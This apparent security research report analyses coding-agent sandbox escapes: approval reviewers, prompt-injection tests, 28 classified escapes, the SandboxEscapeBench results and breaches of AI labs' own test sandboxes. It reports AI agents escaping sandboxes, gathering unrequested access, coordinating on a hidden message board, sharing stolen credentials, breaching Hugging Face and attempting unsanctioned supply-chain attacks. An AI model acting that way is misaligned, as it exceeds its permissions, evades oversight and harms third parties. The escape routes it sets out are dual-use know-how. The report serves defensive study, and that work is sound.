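Administrators can take some of these choices away from users. In Claude Code, they can require the sandbox, stop the program from starting without it, forbid retrying commands outside it and disable bypass mode. In Cursor, they can decide which modes employees may choose, and project settings cannot override this. OpenAI limits its own staff to the two Codex modes that keep the sandbox on. It also restricts network access to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

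Administrators can use OpenAI's limit to rule out full access, but the limit probably wouldn't block a rule that lets every Python command run outside the sandbox, because that is a separate setting. Individual developers usually have no administrator, so the defaults matter more for them. The vendors describe these administrator controls in detail but give no figures for how many organisations use them.

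### Replacing the user with a second model

Vendors increasingly let a model answer approval prompts in place of the user. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex as an option in April 2026. Cursor made its own version the recommended default on 29 May, and Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August. Later versions of Claude Code extended it to every plan.

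These reviewers interrupt people far less. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. In artificial test cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far, such as transferring data the user had not meant to share. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers blocked 13.6%.

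Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each, and because a model rather than a person graded the harm.

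Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each. None succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% did in bypass mode, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded under full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, though part of this difference may come from the sandbox, which full access also removes. OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test.

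The effect of a reviewer's mistake depends on whether there is also a sandbox. In Codex, the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so everything else stays confined even if the reviewer is wrong. Cursor works in a similar way for shell commands. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so in that setup each of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed in the experiment would have run with the user's full rights. Auto mode may well be safer than a tired person clicking "yes", but it does not replace a sandbox.

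Reviewers also struggle when the dangerous instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's engineers concluded that model-based defences had nothing unusual to detect, because the request came from the user, and that only limits on files and network access would reliably have stopped it. Auto mode now has a rule against approving any transfer of secrets to outsiders, which should catch some attacks of this kind. Claude Code's sandbox would have let the agent read the credentials by default, but it would have asked for approval before connecting to an unfamiliar server.

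## How many of the disclosed failures were configuration errors?

Of 28 publicly disclosed escapes from coding agent sandboxes, one was caused by a configuration error in the narrow sense and ten by configuration errors in the broad sense, which adds nine boundary design errors. Many of the cases could reasonably be assigned to another cause. If every doubtful case moved in the same direction, the narrow total could fall to 0 or rise to 8, and the broad total could fall to 5 or rise to 17.

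### Which cases count

A case is a publicly described flaw in a coding agent or sandbox product that let activity inside a working sandbox have an effect outside it that the sandbox should have prevented. The description must be specific enough to identify a cause. A flaw found in several products counts once.

These conditions exclude some well-known findings:

- GhostApproval and similar flaws deceived the user or a command filter, and the published accounts do not involve a sandbox.
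- Armadin's attack on Claude Cowork started on the host and moved into the virtual machine.
- GitSpawn, the set of eight findings about Git's helper setting that Grith describes, relied on settings that could arrive with the project, so nothing had to get out of a sandbox.
- Most of the 81 reports by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman have no individual public description.

Some escapes have two causes. If a bug and a design error both contributed to an escape, it counts as a bug, which lowers the broad total. If the user had changed a setting, the escape counts as an override only if the user should have expected the result.

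### Pillar's seven findings

None of the seven flaws that Cohen and colleagues published was a bug in an operating system's isolation. The attack on Antigravity's macOS profile came closest, but it depended on gaps in the profile, which Google wrote.

Two of the seven failures, the attack on Antigravity's profile and the one through Docker Desktop, required the user to have changed a setting. Neither counts as an override here, because the sandbox was still on and the user had little reason to expect an escape. The other five needed no such change. For example, NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* describes the Python flaw as working in Cursor's Auto-Run Sandbox mode, which is the default.

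| Case | Cause | Reason | Other plausible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity: macOS profile | Permissive default | The profile allowed everything that Google had not listed | Override, boundary design error, enforcement flaw |
| Antigravity: task file | Boundary design error | The editor ran tasks from a file the agent could write | Permissive default, enforcement flaw |
| Cursor: Python interpreter | Boundary design error | An extension outside the sandbox ran programs from the project folder | Permissive default |
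| Cursor: relocated Git settings | Boundary design error | Git, outside the sandbox, followed settings the agent could write | Enforcement flaw |
| Cursor: another agent's hooks | Boundary design error | Cursor ran commands from a file the agent could write | None |
| Codex: trusted Git command | Enforcement flaw | The filter checked the command's name but not its options | Permissive default |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI: Docker Desktop | Boundary design error | The agent could send orders to a powerful service outside the sandbox | Override |

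That makes one configuration error in the narrow sense and six in the broad sense, but only the classification of the hooks case is hard to dispute. Cursor had a rule protecting Git's settings, but it missed a folder with an unusual name, so one could fairly call that failure an enforcement flaw. Codex's list of trusted commands and Cursor's automatic search for Python interpreters were both on by default. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7* (Lisichkin, 2026) calls Antigravity's incomplete list of blocked files the same mistake as its allow-by-default profile. Depending on how one reads these cases, between zero and five of Pillar's seven findings are configuration errors in the narrow sense, and between three and seven are in the broad sense.

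### The other 21 cases

Most of the remaining cases came from mistakes in the vendors' code. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* (Fogel, 2026) describes an early example, a Codex escape from September 2025. Codex set the limits on where the model could write based on a working folder that the model itself had chosen. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that Cursor allowed some commands built into the shell even when the user's list of approved commands was empty.

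Other mistakes were in the sandbox rules that agents wrote. CodeAnt AI found that Claude Code on macOS could treat characters in a folder's name as a wildcard. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman describe a rule that protected a settings file but not the folder containing it. They also describe a routine in Claude Code that could grant write access to the whole disk after following a link.

A flaw in Codex is the hardest of the 21 to classify. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested 55 uses of ordinary commands that can write files or start other programs. With Codex's read-only sandbox on, none made a lasting change. But when a developer had also written rules approving those commands, Codex accepted 39 of the 55 and ran accepted commands without the sandbox, even though read-only mode was still selected. This could be an override, because the developer had loosened a protection. But few people would expect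 a rule that skips an approval prompt to switch off the sandbox as well, and Li calls the fault an enforcement defect.

| Case | Cause | Reason | Other plausible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: Git settings (CVE-2026-26268) | Boundary design error | The agent could change settings that Git followed outside the sandbox | Enforcement flaw |
| Gemini CLI: shared settings folder | Boundary design error | Google gave the container write access to settings used on the host | None |
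| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: DNS | Boundary design error | Programs could send data out through name lookups | Enforcement flaw |
| Vercel Sandbox: certificates | Boundary design error | An approved server could pass data to an unapproved one | None |
| Claude Code: missing settings file | Enforcement flaw | The protection worked only if the file already existed | None |
| Codex: missing settings folder | Enforcement flaw | The file-writing tool could create the folder without approval | Boundary design error |
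| DeepSeek Harness: sandbox switch | Enforcement flaw | The agent could turn off its sandbox without approval | Boundary design error |
| Claude Code: empty domain list | Enforcement flaw | The code misread the strictest setting | Permissive default |
| Claude Code: malformed server name | Enforcement flaw | Two components read the same name differently | None |
| Docker Sandboxes: leaked keys | Enforcement flaw | An add-on could send the developer's real keys to an attacker | None |
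| Codex: JavaScript sandbox | Enforcement flaw | Code escaped a restricted environment that the operating system did not provide | None |
| Several agents: links to new files | Enforcement flaw | File tools mishandled one kind of link | None |
| Claude Code: redirected edit | Enforcement flaw | Sandboxed code could send an edit outside the project | None |
| Codex: working folder | Enforcement flaw | The model's own output set the limits on its writing | None |
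| Cursor: shell commands | Enforcement flaw | The filter ignored commands built into the shell | Permissive default |
| Claude Code: folder name | Enforcement flaw | The code read an ordinary name as a wildcard | None |
| Several agents: renamed folder | Enforcement flaw | The rule covered a file but not the folder around it | None |
| Claude Code: write access after a link | Enforcement flaw | The code miscalculated where commands could write | None |
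| Codex: approval rules | Enforcement flaw | Approving a command also removed the sandbox | Override |
| Vercel Sandbox: KVM | Isolation flaw | The virtual machine technology had a bug | None |
| Claude Cowork: SharedRoot | Isolation flaw | A kernel bug exposed files that the virtual machine could reach | Boundary design error |

The case for classifying the empty domain list as a permissive default is weak, because the user had chosen the strictest option. It looks like a permissive default because of the result, which SecurityWeek describes as "allow everything".

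### How far the answer moves

| Cases | Number | Narrow sense (range) | Broad sense (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar's findings | 7 | 1 (0–5) | 6 (3–7) |
| Other cases | 21 | 0 (0–3) | 4 (2–10) |
| All | 28 | 1, or 4% (0–8, or 0–29%) | 10, or 36% (5–17, or 18–61%) |

Configuration errors in the narrow sense are a minority under every classification of the cases. In the broad sense, they are a majority only if nearly all the doubtful cases are counted as configuration errors. Enforcement flaws are the largest group, with 16 of the 28 cases. Together with boundary design errors, they account for 25 cases, and for at least 18 under the least favourable classification. The finding that vendors' own code and design caused most of these escapes is therefore much more secure than any figure for configuration errors.

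Li's results support the low figure for configuration errors in the narrow sense. Across eight coding agents, Li traced the failures to 17 root causes: 15 enforcement defects and two permissive defaults (12%). Li tested command checks, not shared folders and services, so the results provide little evidence about boundary design errors.

The result depends as much on which cases are included as on how they are classified. Pillar supplied a quarter of the cases but six of the ten configuration errors in the broad sense, because its researchers were examining what programs outside the sandbox do with an agent's files. Without Pillar's findings, the broad figure falls to 4 of 21, or 19%. Including GitSpawn would raise it to 18 of 36, or 50%, if its eight findings counted as eight boundary design errors, or to 11 of 29, or 38%, if they counted as one because they all use the same Git setting.

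### Is a badly drawn boundary a configuration error?

Container security offers an argument for counting vendors' mistakes as configuration errors. When an operator gives a container access to the Docker socket or a sensitive host folder, security specialists call it a misconfiguration. Google made the same kind of choice when it gave Gemini CLI's container write access to the user's settings folder. In both cases, the container software and the kernel worked correctly, and the fix is to stop sharing the socket or folder. It would be strange to call the mistake a configuration error when an operator makes it on one server but not when a vendor makes it for every customer. This broad sense of the term also groups together failures that stronger isolation often would not fix.

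The case against calling these failures configuration errors is that the term implies a correct configuration exists, and some of these products may not have one. A coding agent has to write to the project folder, and Lisichkin argues that no list of files can make that safe while programs outside the sandbox trust what the agent writes. The term can also mislead customers by suggesting that they should check their settings, when most of these products offered no setting that would have helped. If "configuration" covers every badly placed boundary, it covers so many failures that calling it the main cause gives little guidance on what to fix.

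A failure can reasonably be counted as a configuration error if stricter use of existing controls would have stopped the escape and left the agent useful. Three of the nine boundary design errors meet this test: Gemini CLI's settings folder, access to Docker Desktop and probably AgentCore's name lookups. The five cases involving project files do not, for the reason Lisichkin gives. Vercel's certificate problem doesn't either, because the sandbox contacted only servers that the customer had approved. Adding the three to Antigravity's profile gives 4 of 28, or 14%, which is a better estimate of what people usually mean by a configuration error than 4% or 36%.

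### Failures that never enter the count

No case was caused mainly by an override, largely because of how the cases were selected. The count covers only escapes, which require a working sandbox, so it excludes incidents in which the user had switched the sandbox off, including Claude Code's deletions of users' files.

Such settings rarely leave a public record either. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off per-command approval and whose machines held credentials for the company's live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. The tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so no data was lost and the company did not treat the deletions as incidents. The same settings would have let an agent delete an important table, but no product had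 malfunctioned, so there was nothing to patch and no reason for a CVE.

Salomon and colleagues work for Bluebear Security, and they present the example as an illustration, not as evidence of how common such settings are. They propose that companies keep a record of each dangerous combination of settings and access until somebody reduces the access or formally accepts the risk. Permissive defaults sometimes get a CVE. For example, CVE-2025-55284, which Salomon and colleagues cite, came from an overly broad list of commands that Claude Code ran without confirmation. At least nine of the 28 escapes have their own CVEs, but the only permissive default among the 28, Antigravity's profile, is not one of them.

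Researchers also concentrate on popular products. At least 18 of the 28 cases involve products from Anthropic, OpenAI or Cursor, the three companies whose agents were targets at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026. Several attempts there against Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendor already knew about, according to Rashidi. A single product can dominate a count. Li found 171 public advisories about attackers bypassing command approval between July 2025 and October 2026, and 113 of them concerned one open-source agent, OpenClaw. That could mean OpenClaw is less secure, or that more people examined it and its developers published more of the findings.

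Vendors' decisions also affect which failures get recorded. Only one of the 13 sandbox escapes that Ashkenazi and Tsukerman reported had a CVE when they gave their talk. They warned that a coding agent with few CVEs probably has more than a few vulnerabilities. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* reports that the server-name flaw existed from 20 October 2025 to 31 March 2026, and it became public only because Aonan Guan wrote about it. The count includes reports that vendors rejected but researchers published anyway, and nobody knows how many other researchers gave up after a rejection.

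The count is a poor guide to harm because nearly all the cases are demonstrations by researchers. A flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole host also counts the same as one that leaks a key, and five rarely used weaknesses would count for more than one bad default that affects every user.

### Why research has not settled the question

Academic work could correct for these biases, but researchers tend to study each part of the problem separately. Rashidi's July 2026 review of 39 papers includes five on isolation, six on access control and two on timing flaws, in which a program checks something and then acts on it after it has changed. None of the isolation and access-control papers compared the two approaches on a shared test, so a vendor cannot learn from them whether stronger isolation or narrower permissions would stop more attacks.

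Real escapes cross these divisions. Exploiting the link flaw that Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found in several agents required both a sandboxed command and a file tool outside the sandbox, and the link could change between the tool's check and its write. Researchers who study isolation, access control and timing could each examine a different part of that failure and report a different cause. Andronchik and Lokhmakov make a similar division when they describe Marchand and colleagues' test of AI models as "orthogonal" to their own study of isolation engines.

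The largest gap concerns badly written rules. Rashidi found that every enforcement method in the review assumes the policy is correct, and none of the papers on those methods examines what happens when the policy is too permissive. The closest evidence is a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had posted on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the method. An incomplete list could count as a configuration error, since a tool may enforce it exactly as written. If most lists in real use are this weak, configuration errors could be far more common than the 28 escapes suggest. But the study didn't measure successful attacks, and some of those developers may also have used a sandbox.

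A search summary said another paper had sorted 204 reports of agent misuse into misconfigurations and other causes. Rashidi left this breakdown out because the paper's abstract gave only a total of 290 reports across 13 agent frameworks. Rashidi checked abstracts rather than full texts for such claims, so the paper itself may contain a breakdown.

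## Do more capable models need a misconfiguration to escape?

More capable models do not need a misconfiguration to escape. In tests published in 2026, the strongest model escaped from containers through publicly known software flaws as well as misconfigurations, and later models have found previously unknown flaws. Misconfigurations still matter, because models that were supposed to exploit a difficult flaw took an easier route when the testers had left one open.

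Most of the 28 disclosed escapes are demonstrations by security researchers, so they don't show which weaknesses an agent could find and exploit without help. The best evidence on that comes from SandboxEscapeBench, a test that Marchand and colleagues built at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

### How the test works

Each task runs a container inside a virtual machine, which serves as the host. The testers put a secret line of text in a file on the virtual machine, and the model succeeds if it submits that exact text. A model that escapes from the container is still inside the virtual machine, so it can't harm the testers' own systems.

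The model gets a command line in the container, usually with administrator rights, and an instruction to escape. It has no web search, and the testers don't tell it which weakness they have planted. There are 18 tasks: four in the orchestration layer, eight in the container runtime and six in the kernel. A security expert rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 5. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and their ratings never differed from the first expert's by more than two levels.

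Eight of the tasks depend on careless settings, such as a privileged container or an exposed Docker socket, and the other ten on software flaws with CVEs from 2016 to 2024. The easiest tasks all involve careless settings and the hardest all involve software flaws, as the table shows. Its last column gives early results for Claude Opus 4.5, which attempted each task five times.

| Level | Careless settings | Published flaws | Estimated time for an expert | Opus 4.5 successes |
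|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Under 10 minutes | 15 of 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10–30 minutes | 15 of 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 14 of 35 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 1–2 hours | 0 of 15 |

The paper gives two overall success rates for Opus 4.5, 49% and 56%. The table uses 49%, which fits the results by level. Opus 4.5 escaped 14 times at level 3 and never at higher levels, so it could have escaped in at most 44 of 90 runs, or 49%. Reaching that rate implies that it escaped in every run at levels 1 and 2.

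### The first results

OpenAI's GPT-5 also succeeded in 40% of its level 3 runs, and no model in the first group solved anything at level 4 or 5. At that point, a model could escape reliably only if someone had misconfigured the container. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* adds that every successful escape used a weakness that was already public.

Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of runs and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27%, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened it. It may also have been less willing to try. GPT-5.2 initially refused four of the 18 tasks, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its budget, whereas Opus 4.5 never stopped early. GPT-5.2's score may therefore understate what it could do for an attacker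 who found a way past its refusals.

### Larger budgets and hints

The first group of models could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run. Each tenfold increase in this budget raised the average success rate across tasks by about the same number of percentage points. On a single task, however, a model may fail at every small budget and then succeed once it has enough tokens, so a few short failed attempts are poor evidence that a sandbox is safe. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford many attempts.

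Marchand and colleagues also ran a version where they told the model what the weakness was. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, this hint greatly helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so finding the weakness was probably what held them back early on. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things about its environment while searching, and that the hint made it stop searching too soon.

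GPT-5's results suggest that not telling an agent about a careless setting protects the operator for a short time at most.

### Claude Mythos Preview solves every task

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than five months after it released Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks, including the kernel exploits at level 5, at least once in five attempts.

The comparison with Opus 4.5 is unfair because the newer models could use 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the earlier limit. Some of the improvement must come from the higher token limit. But three other new models had the same limit and failed about twice as often as Mythos Preview, so the model also made a difference.

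| Model | Failed runs, of 90 | Failed runs in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

The crashes were a new problem. A model would try a destructive exploit, usually early in the run, and break the sandbox so badly that no more commands could run. Marchand and colleagues count these runs as failures because a crash on a real system would alert the operator and stop the agent. All of Mythos Preview's failures were crashes, so the test did not show that any task was too hard for it.

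A crash can also do damage. Across the newer models, 18 of the 75 crashes made the virtual machine stop responding. On a shared server, a similar crash caused by an agent in one container would take down the host and interrupt everyone else's work, but the benchmark records it as a failed escape.

Mythos Preview's results show that a model doesn't need a misconfiguration to escape if the host has an unpatched flaw. The newest of the ten flaws in the test dates from 2024, so an operator who keeps software up to date should have none of them. Not every operator does this, and some sandbox products are slow to adopt new versions of their isolation engines.

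### Mistakes in the test's own setup

While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four cases in which a model escaped by a route they had not planned. In two of them, the model logged in to the virtual machine with a default password or a publicly known key that came with the virtual machine software. In the other two, the model used a different, easier flaw in the same old kernel. Opus 4.5 did this even though the testers had left a ready-made exploit for the intended flaw within its reach.

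The first two are configuration errors in the narrow sense, made by specialists who were building a test of sandbox security. AISI says they illustrate how easily gaps appear "even when designed by security-conscious teams". They also suggest that models able to exploit bugs will still use configuration errors, because a model with a goal takes whatever route works and a default password is easier to use than a kernel exploit.

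### From planted weaknesses to real sandboxes

The testers put a weakness in every container in the benchmark, so the scores measure a model's ability to escape but not how common each weakness is outside the benchmark. A model that always escapes through an exposed Docker socket is dangerous in a container that has one, but its score can't be used to estimate how many containers do.

The conditions also favoured the models. Nobody monitored the containers or tried to stop an attack, and the instructions told the models to escape and assured them they had permission. In other respects the test may have been too hard, since the agents were simple and had no web search or long-term memory.

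For coding agents, the most important gap is that no task involves a vendor-written command filter, file-name check or network proxy. Flaws in this kind of enforcement code caused 16 of the 28 disclosed escapes. The tasks also leave out editors on the host that run files from the project folder. Mythos Preview's perfect coverage of the 18 tasks therefore doesn't show how well Cursor's or OpenAI's own code would withstand an escape attempt.

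A model's ability to carry out an attack also does not show whether it will do so when nobody has asked it to. AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Agents have also broken out of AI laboratories' own test sandboxes.

### The "zero-day" in Claude Cowork

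In July 2026, news reports said that an AI agent had escaped from a virtual machine through a Linux zero-day, a flaw that the software's developers don't know about when it is first exploited. The reports were about SharedRoot, an attack on Claude Cowork that Accomplish AI disclosed on 23 July.

It is doubtful that the Linux flaw was a zero-day, although TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* and SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* both call it one. The SC Media UK article says that Linux developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, more than a month before the disclosure. Accomplish AI may have started using it before the fix, but by late July anyone still exposed to it had an unpatched flaw, much like the ones in SandboxEscapeBench.

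The escape required both the flaw and the virtual machine's write access to the Mac's files. SharedRoot is weak evidence of what a model can discover for itself, because the news accounts credit the researchers with working out how to exploit the flaw.

### Models that find unknown flaws

Better evidence comes from people who have asked models to look for new flaws. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, told a security conference in 2026 that he had used Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that he had never found one before. These flaws don't necessarily offer a way out of a container, but containers depend on the same kernel, and a model that can find old bugs in one part of it can probably find them in other parts.

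Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, measured this ability more systematically in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra improved most on the easy challenges but still failed on some targets, as the zeros in the last row show.

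OpenAI calls its formal threshold for this level of ability "Critical". A model can reach it by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and building working exploits for them without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes it as the first OpenAI model to reach the threshold, and reports that it found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own.

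A model with this ability could in principle escape from a carefully configured, fully patched container. Whether it would escape a particular sandbox depends on how much of the host's software it can reach and how many bugs earlier searches of that software missed.

### A hardened network and a router mistake

In November 2026, AISI ran its hardest test of this kind on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated company network on which models practise attacks). AISI spent five months on the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy did not.

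The models started on a machine that could connect to the network but had no account on it, and they had to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

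Besides trying known attacks, the models formed theories about the protected services, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

But even the most impressive result so far involved a misconfiguration. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), an error in a router's configuration let the models pass as machines inside the network. They could therefore reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

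The router misconfiguration let the models skip a stage, and nobody knows how they would have done without it. But it didn't give them administrator control. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never succeeded, so the error can't have been enough by itself. The later stages required original research against hardened services, and both newer models did this successfully every time.

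AISI lists several other conditions that made the attack easier. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's protections for passwords, and the systems lacked patches released from September onwards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.

Zero Energy also tests a network rather than a sandbox. The models were connected to their targets from the start, which a sandbox with no network access would have prevented. The result matters most for operators who let an agent reach internal services and rely on those services' own defenses.

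### Which weaknesses matter as models improve

A weak model can escape only through a simple weakness, such as a privileged container, so careful settings remove most of the risk that it will find its own way out. Mythos Preview can also use published flaws, so how quickly the operator installs patches matters too. Careful settings and quick patching are both necessary against a model that finds new flaws, but they may still not be enough, because neither removes a bug that nobody else has found.

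A model with many ways to escape will probably take the easiest. The models that logged in with default credentials during the development of SandboxEscapeBench did so, and the models in Zero Energy used the router mistake. If careless settings stay common, they could remain the usual way out long after models have stopped needing them. More capable models have more alternatives, but configuration errors would cause a smaller share of escapes only once operators had fixed the easy problems.

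Operators may not have long to do that. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Newer models have since exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

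AISI found in 2025 that downloadable models, whose safeguards are easier to remove, trailed the best models in hacking ability by six to ten months. It has since measured a narrower gap, though it warns that downloadable models may not match the latest jumps as quickly. With a ten-month gap, a downloadable model could exploit a flaw ten months from now that only the best model can exploit today. The slowest of the sandbox products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied took more than 15 months to adopt a new version of its engine.

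## What failed when AI laboratories' own test sandboxes were breached?

In most of the breaches that AI laboratories have explained, the testers had left the model with access to something it should not have been able to reach. The most serious breach, in July 2026, also depended on previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's agents found these flaws in a service that its sandboxes shared, used them to get onto the internet, and broke into another company's systems.

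Test sandboxes face harsher conditions than the products described in earlier sections. Testers often tell a model to attack something, switch off safeguards that customers would have, and repeat the test hundreds or thousands of times. These incidents are good evidence of how a sandbox boundary fails under pressure, but they don't show how often an ordinary user's agent would attack one.

### o1 and Claude Mythos Preview

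OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, published in September 2024, describes an early case. The model had to break into a target container and retrieve hidden text, called a flag, but a bug in the test's infrastructure had stopped the container from starting. While looking for its target, o1 found that a misconfiguration had left Docker's control service exposed on the virtual machine that hosted the test. It used Docker to obtain the flag without solving the challenge.

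Like the exposed Docker sockets described earlier, this was a boundary design error, and so a configuration error in the broad sense. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign, but also noted that the model had gathered extra access once its task proved impossible. The same thing happened on a much larger scale in 2026.

Claude Mythos Preview escaped its test sandbox because Anthropic had told it to try. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model used a "moderately sophisticated" exploit to reach the internet from a restricted environment. It then messaged a researcher and published details of what it had done. According to Blain's *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026), nobody had asked it to do either.

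Anthropic has not published the technical cause of the escape. Blain analyses it as an arithmetic overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space a program has set aside for it. Blain says this is an assumption based on unverified secondary accounts, and that the argument fails if the assumption is wrong. But the paper's section on future work describes the overflow as if it had happened. Mythos Preview did find an old overflow in the OpenBSD operating system during the same testing, but Anthropic does not identify it as the cause of the escape.

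Blain also develops a tool that detects such overflows, and so benefits if they were to blame. The word "exploit" suggests that the model used a bug rather than access that had been left open. It doesn't indicate whether the bug was in the isolation technology or in Anthropic's own code, so nobody outside the company can tell what caused this escape.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

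OpenAI has published far more about the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted internally. The timeline below comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

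| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to Artifactory, the first known case. |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and begin using Artifactory as a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and notices forbidden internet access. |
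| 26 June | Agents use another flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic brings Artifactory down. Responders discover the takeover, rebuild the service and block the known flaw. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
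| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 9 July | Two agents separately take control of the virtual machine beneath their sandbox. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 13 July | Agents use another unknown flaw to steal the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator credentials. |
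| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | Agents use a published kernel flaw to take over a machine that runs Artifactory. A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and discloses its role. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

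Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. When OpenAI contacted the company as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

### Why the agents kept trying

As with o1, many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents could also work for much longer than OpenAI's customers normally allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

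Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

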